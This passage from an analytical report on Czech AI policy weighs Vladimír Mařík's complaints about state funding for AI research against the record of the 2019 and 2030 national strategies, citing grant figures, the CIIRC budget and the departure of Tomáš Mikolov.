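The sandbox is the goal that has survived most clearly. In 2019 the government wanted only a study of the idea by 2021. The AI Act then made a working sandbox compulsory by 2 August 2026. The country missed this deadline too. Preparations for the sandbox were still on the AI Committee's agenda on 1 December 2026, according to MPO (2026). Under the bill, the Czech Standardisation Agency would run the sandbox.

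Compulsory insurance has been less prominent. The ministry did not mention it or compensation for victims when it announced the bill, nor did the Telecommunication Office in its leaflet. Both concentrated on supervision and help for companies.

Czech officials still want to keep regulation light. The Telecommunication Office calls the bill minimalist and promises to add no national requirements to the European ones. Companies that break a rule may get a chance to correct the problem before the authority opens proceedings. In the presentation *AI jako priorita vlády*, the government's commissioner for AI, Kačena (2026), listed a "non-bureaucratic" framework for the act as a way to support Czech AI firms.

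Czech officials also worked to soften the act itself. The European Parliament approved a delay to parts of it. Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, gave Czech negotiators much of the credit. When the act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, Dolejš (2026), in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze*, told companies to expect transparency duties first and stricter rules later. Domácí Politika wrote that the rules for high-risk systems, in areas such as healthcare and employment, took effect the same day, but this is hard to reconcile with the delay.

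Mařík can now influence these decisions more directly than he could in 2019. On the day it approved the bill, the government set up a Government Council for AI, chaired by the prime minister, to coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major decisions. Brejlová's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* lists him among the council's members, who are unpaid and can take their suggestions straight to ministers or the prime minister.

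## Mařík's judgments of state support, set against the record

In May 2019, Mařík spoke warmly of the government's interest in AI research. By 2023 he was publicly complaining that the state was letting this research down, and he made similar complaints in 2024 and 2025. His complaints were about Czech research policy in general. He did not name the 2019 strategy in any of them, and he has given no direct verdict on it.

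### The funding gap of 2023

Mařík (2023), in *CIIRC CTU 10 Years Anniversary*, a set of slides dated 30 May, divided the institute's work into infrastructure, the transfer of results to companies, and excellent research. He wrote that all three had recently been "strongly hit":

- The Ministry of Education had decided to fund no new large research infrastructures for six years. CIIRC had wanted to build one with partners in Brno and Ostrava.
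- The Technology Agency had closed the National Competence Centre for Cybernetics and AI in December 2022, after what he called a non-transparent evaluation.
- Grants for three of CIIRC's best teams were ending that month, and the Ministry of Education had put off its decision on the follow-up projects until early 2024. He thought the gap might kill some excellent teams.

These are specific decisions by named bodies, so they are easier to assess than most of his later remarks. But his figures for the competence centre are confusing. He gave its funding as EUR 9 million on one slide and EUR 12.2 million on another, then wrote that the agency had closed the centre after spending half a billion crowns (about EUR 20 million). He did not explain the highest figure, which may include contributions from companies.

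### The interview of March 2024

Mařík made his fullest criticism in an interview with Hospodářské noviny on 6 March 2024. He said that industry lacked a clear direction and that state support for research was negligible.

Mařík said that the state had no idea what the country should look like in ten years, and that nobody could steer industry or research without such an idea. Czech firms, he said, made screws for cars and parts for computers but had no complex product of their own. He gave drones as an example, saying that "we" had recommended them five years earlier and that the country could have been a drone power by 2022. He did not say who had made the recommendation or to whom. He wanted the government to choose the fields that mattered and subsidise research in them.

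Mařík came closest to judging the 2019 strategy when he said that the country could not turn its many partial national strategies into a real science policy. He may have been thinking of the AI strategy, but there were many others. In its 2030 strategy, the Czech government lists more than fifteen related national plans, on subjects from semiconductors to consumer policy.

Mařík's claim that the state had no vision goes too far, since the 2019 strategy had research priorities and goals for 2035. His remark about turning strategies into policy is better supported, because the strategy committed very little money.

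His complaints about money were more detailed. He said that in 2022 the state had supported large research infrastructures only if they had already received funding for eight to ten years, which ruled out CIIRC's new one. When the interviewer brought up Roboprox, a robotics project that had just won almost half a billion crowns, Mařík agreed that it was one of the institute's greatest recent successes in winning state support, but said it had taken enormous effort and lobbying. In the same call, the Ministry of Education had rejected Next-AI, a proposal for a national AI centre prepared by about twenty leading Czech experts.

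According to Mařík, the ministry distributed more than 12 billion crowns in that call without a single expert review, and four of its officials decided the appeals. This serious accusation comes from a disappointed applicant, and the interview includes no reply from the ministry.

Mařík blamed the law on universities as well as the government of the day. He wanted a new law because elected managers had to answer to academic senates in which students could hold great power. He thought this kept Czech universities from advising the state as their counterparts abroad did. He also complained that no Czech education minister had visited CIIRC in its ten years, although Angela Merkel had.

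Mařík was part of the system he criticised. According to the newspaper, he was then vice-chair of the Council for Research, Development and Innovation and had once headed the Technology Agency's research council. He probably knew the system well, but some of its failures may have been his own council's. However, the council only gave advice, and the ministries and agencies ran the grant competitions he complained about.

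### Mikolov's departure

Tomáš Mikolov is an AI researcher best known for word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers. He returned from the United States to work at CIIRC around 2020. In the 2024 interview Mařík called him the father of ChatGPT, which is an exaggeration, and said that Mikolov had won no Czech grants. Some committees had found his proposals too visionary for the Czech Republic, and others too mundane. Mařík suspected that nobody really wanted Mikolov there because he set too high a standard for other researchers.

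Mikolov left CTU on 27 March 2025, the day of the Prague panel at which Mařík stressed support for science. According to the moderator's report, *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, the panel also discussed how to keep top researchers in the country. Her report does not quote Mařík or mention any comment by him on the national strategy.

He was blunter in CIIRC CTU's *Background to the departure of top scientist Mikolov*, where he called the evaluation of Mikolov's projects "amateurish and unqualified". He said bureaucrats who did not understand the field were increasingly making the decisions instead of experts.

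Other researchers had similar complaints. CIIRC CTU's *Question marks around Czech grants not only for AI research*, a summary of an article on the news site Lupa.cz, names Michal Pěchouček and Josef Šivic and mainly blames evaluation rather than a lack of money. It also says that Mikolov had won no "significant" grants in five years, a weaker claim than Mařík's "zero".

Šivic's case shows that the system sometimes supported strong researchers generously. Mařík's 2023 slides list EUR 5.2 million over six years for Šivic's team at CIIRC, from a Ministry of Education programme. Evaluators may still have treated Šivic's later proposals badly.

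Neither of CIIRC's notices includes a reply from the grant agencies or any of the referees' reports. The conflicting reasons Mařík described do not prove incompetence, since one proposal can be too ambitious and another too ordinary. Complaints from several respected researchers are better evidence of a problem than one researcher's rejected proposals, but they do not show that the evaluators were unqualified.

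### How much of the 2019 strategy the government carried out

The ministry reviewed the 2019 strategy at the turn of 2022 and 2023. The government had originally planned yearly progress reports, but this is the only review it describes in the 2030 strategy. The Czech government published these counts:

| Goals for | Met | In progress | Not carried out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 39 | 38 | 13 | 90 |
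| 2027 | 9 | 37 | 17 | 63 |
| 2035 | 1 | 18 | 5 | 24 |
| All | 49 | 93 | 35 | 177 |

A year after the deadline for the 2021 goals, the only ones yet due, the government had met 43 percent of them. The overall result looks decent, with about 80 percent of all the goals met or in progress.

The method was also generous. The ministry worked with the bodies responsible for each chapter, so those bodies were partly assessing their own work, although universities, companies and other outside partners also took part. Each goal counted equally, whether it was a public consultation or a European research centre. The published summary has no definition of "in progress".

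The OECD repeated the totals in its country note, so the note does not independently confirm them. The OECD also described the 49 and 93 as projects, whereas the ministry had counted goals.

The results by subject are more useful for testing Mařík's complaints. The government did best on the labour market and education. The goals it had not carried out were mainly in industry and public administration, research, and law and ethics, and it did worst on law and ethics. Mařík saw the least support in industry and research, so the review partly fits his criticism. It does not show whether the state spent enough, because the ministry counted goals rather than spending.

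### Public money for AI research

The best figures come from a 2023 study by the Technology Centre Prague, which the Czech government used in the 2030 strategy. Public bodies had put 11.44 billion crowns into AI projects since 2017. The largest sources were:

- the Technology Agency, with more than 4.5 billion crowns, mostly for applied research or for projects that only touched on AI;
- the Ministry of Education, with about 3.3 billion, of which almost 2.7 billion went to projects developing research infrastructure;
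- the Czech Science Foundation, with just over 1 billion.

Only part of this money paid for research on AI itself. The government put basic and applied research at about 2 billion crowns each, which together make roughly a third of the total. Research on AI technology was not the main aim of the remaining projects. The OECD, which counted 847 projects, put basic and applied research at 2 billion crowns combined, so the share may be even smaller.

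The OECD put government investment in AI research and development at 1.2 to 1.3 billion crowns a year between 2021 and 2023, and Mařík's word "negligible" is too strong for a total of that size. State grants for 2017 were 260 million crowns, so spending seems to have gone up, although the two figures probably cover different things.

Mařík has a better case when he compares Czech spending with Germany's. He said the German government spent EUR 2 billion a year on AI, while the Czech figure is about EUR 50 million. Germany has nearly eight times as many people, so it would be spending about five times as much per person. But he gave no source for the German figure, and it may include more than research.

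The government largely agreed with Mařík. Its 2030 strategy called public support for AI research insufficient, said the country had no adequate long-term funding reserved for AI, and warned that the country could quickly lose its research potential as a result. Governments do not often describe their own spending this way, so the admission is some evidence for his view. But it is not wholly independent of his circle, because AICZECHIA, the platform he had first led, helped the Technology Centre prepare the study.

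Other digital goals did receive money. The OECD lists a subsidy for adults taking digital courses, launched in 2023 with EU recovery funds and worth about 2 billion crowns. That is roughly what the government says basic AI research had received since 2017.

### CIIRC's self-sufficiency

CIIRC had a budget of 501 million crowns in 2022. According to Mařík, less than 3 percent of it was institutional funding, money a research institute receives for its long-term development without having to win a particular project. That is at most 15 million crowns. The institute had to find nearly everything else through grants and contracts.

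Mařík has also presented this as an achievement. In his Czech Radio interview with Čabáková, from around 2025, he said that CIIRC was "self-sustainable" without much institutional money from the government, drawing only 5 percent of CTU's budget and living largely on research for big corporations. He regretted that very little of the money was Czech, so CIIRC served Czech industry less than he had hoped at the start.

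CIIRC received public money even though it was described as "self-sustainable". Since 2018 it had won 61 national projects and 41 EU projects, compared with 25 industrial contracts. These figures don't include the value of each project, so the industrial contracts may have been larger. But the three teams whose grants ended in 2023 had relied on public money from what the OECD calls the largest state-funded initiative in Czech AI research.

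The OECD's entry for CIIRC gives the institute's funding as 499.92 million crowns, almost exactly the institute's budget for 2022. This is probably its whole income rather than a grant from the state.

CIIRC's finances therefore weaken Mařík's complaint about the amount of state funding but support his complaint about its stability. An institute with 61 national projects had not gone without state support. But with so little guaranteed income, it could not easily keep a team together while a ministry postponed a decision for half a year or more.

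Mařík's worst fears have not come true so far. In 2024 he warned that research teams might have to be disbanded if nothing changed very quickly, and that top researchers would start to leave. Mikolov did leave a year later, but CIIRC as a whole grew from more than 250 researchers in 2023 to more than 300 by the time of the radio interview.

New state money probably helped. Roboprox alone was worth about as much as CIIRC's entire 2022 budget, although it runs for several years. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence followed in 2026, with most of its money coming from the same Technology Agency that had closed the competence centre.

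### Kučerová, the 2030 strategy and Kačena

Lenka Kučerová, the head of prg.ai, made a similar criticism before Mařík did. She told CNN Prima NEWS in 2021 that the government did not fund AI systematically, "despite various strategies and declarations". Like Mařík, she did not name the 2019 strategy, but it was the government's main AI strategy at the time, so her remark comes closer to a judgment on it than anything he said.

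Kučerová argued that the state had to lead because the country lacked companies like Microsoft, Google or Samsung that could support scientists for years. She also blamed the way the government organised its work, since its commissioner for digitalisation had no team, budget or direct powers, and ministries ran their own projects. Mařík wanted a clearer vision, whereas Kučerová put more emphasis on giving someone the power to carry one out. Both spoke for research organisations that stood to gain from more public funding.

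The government adopted the 2030 strategy in July 2024, four months after Mařík's interview. The ministry had sought views through a working group, expert round tables and a public consultation that drew 517 responses. The strategy again covered seven areas, but it added a chapter on security and moved research funding from its own chapter to the background section. The money was to come from the state budget, the national recovery plan, EU programmes and European structural funds, with no fixed sum for AI research.

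The government left the details to an action plan, which was to name a responsible institution and a funding source for each measure. This could fix one of the main weaknesses of the 2019 strategy, in which many commitments had no budget. The OECD reports 19 billion crowns for the government's digitalisation plan in 2025, but this covers all the plan's active projects and is a poor measure of AI funding.

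The clearest new commitment is TWIST, a programme with 5 billion crowns for AI, quantum technology and semiconductors from 2025 to 2031. Its first call is for AI research and development. TWIST partly addresses Mařík's complaint about long-term funding, but its main purpose is to strengthen innovation in existing companies, and the government wanted research funding in general to be tied more closely to practical use. This focus should suit CIIRC's work with manufacturers, but it would probably do less for a researcher like Mikolov, whose proposals some committees had already found too visionary.

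Two years later, Kačena, the government's AI commissioner, still saw many of the same problems. In a presentation on 23 March 2026, he listed weak support for AI research, talent moving abroad, slow adoption of AI by companies and the state, dependence on foreign technology, and start-ups that were not reaching their potential. He was proposing new measures, which gave him a reason to stress the problems, but he was speaking for the state and had no institute to fund.

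Kačena's remedies were more detailed for companies than for researchers. He proposed vouchers for pilot projects modelled on an Irish scheme, a law on start-ups in 2027, and a special programme for AI in healthcare. For research, he listed easier visas for AI specialists, better infrastructure and support for research and development, but gave no funding figures.
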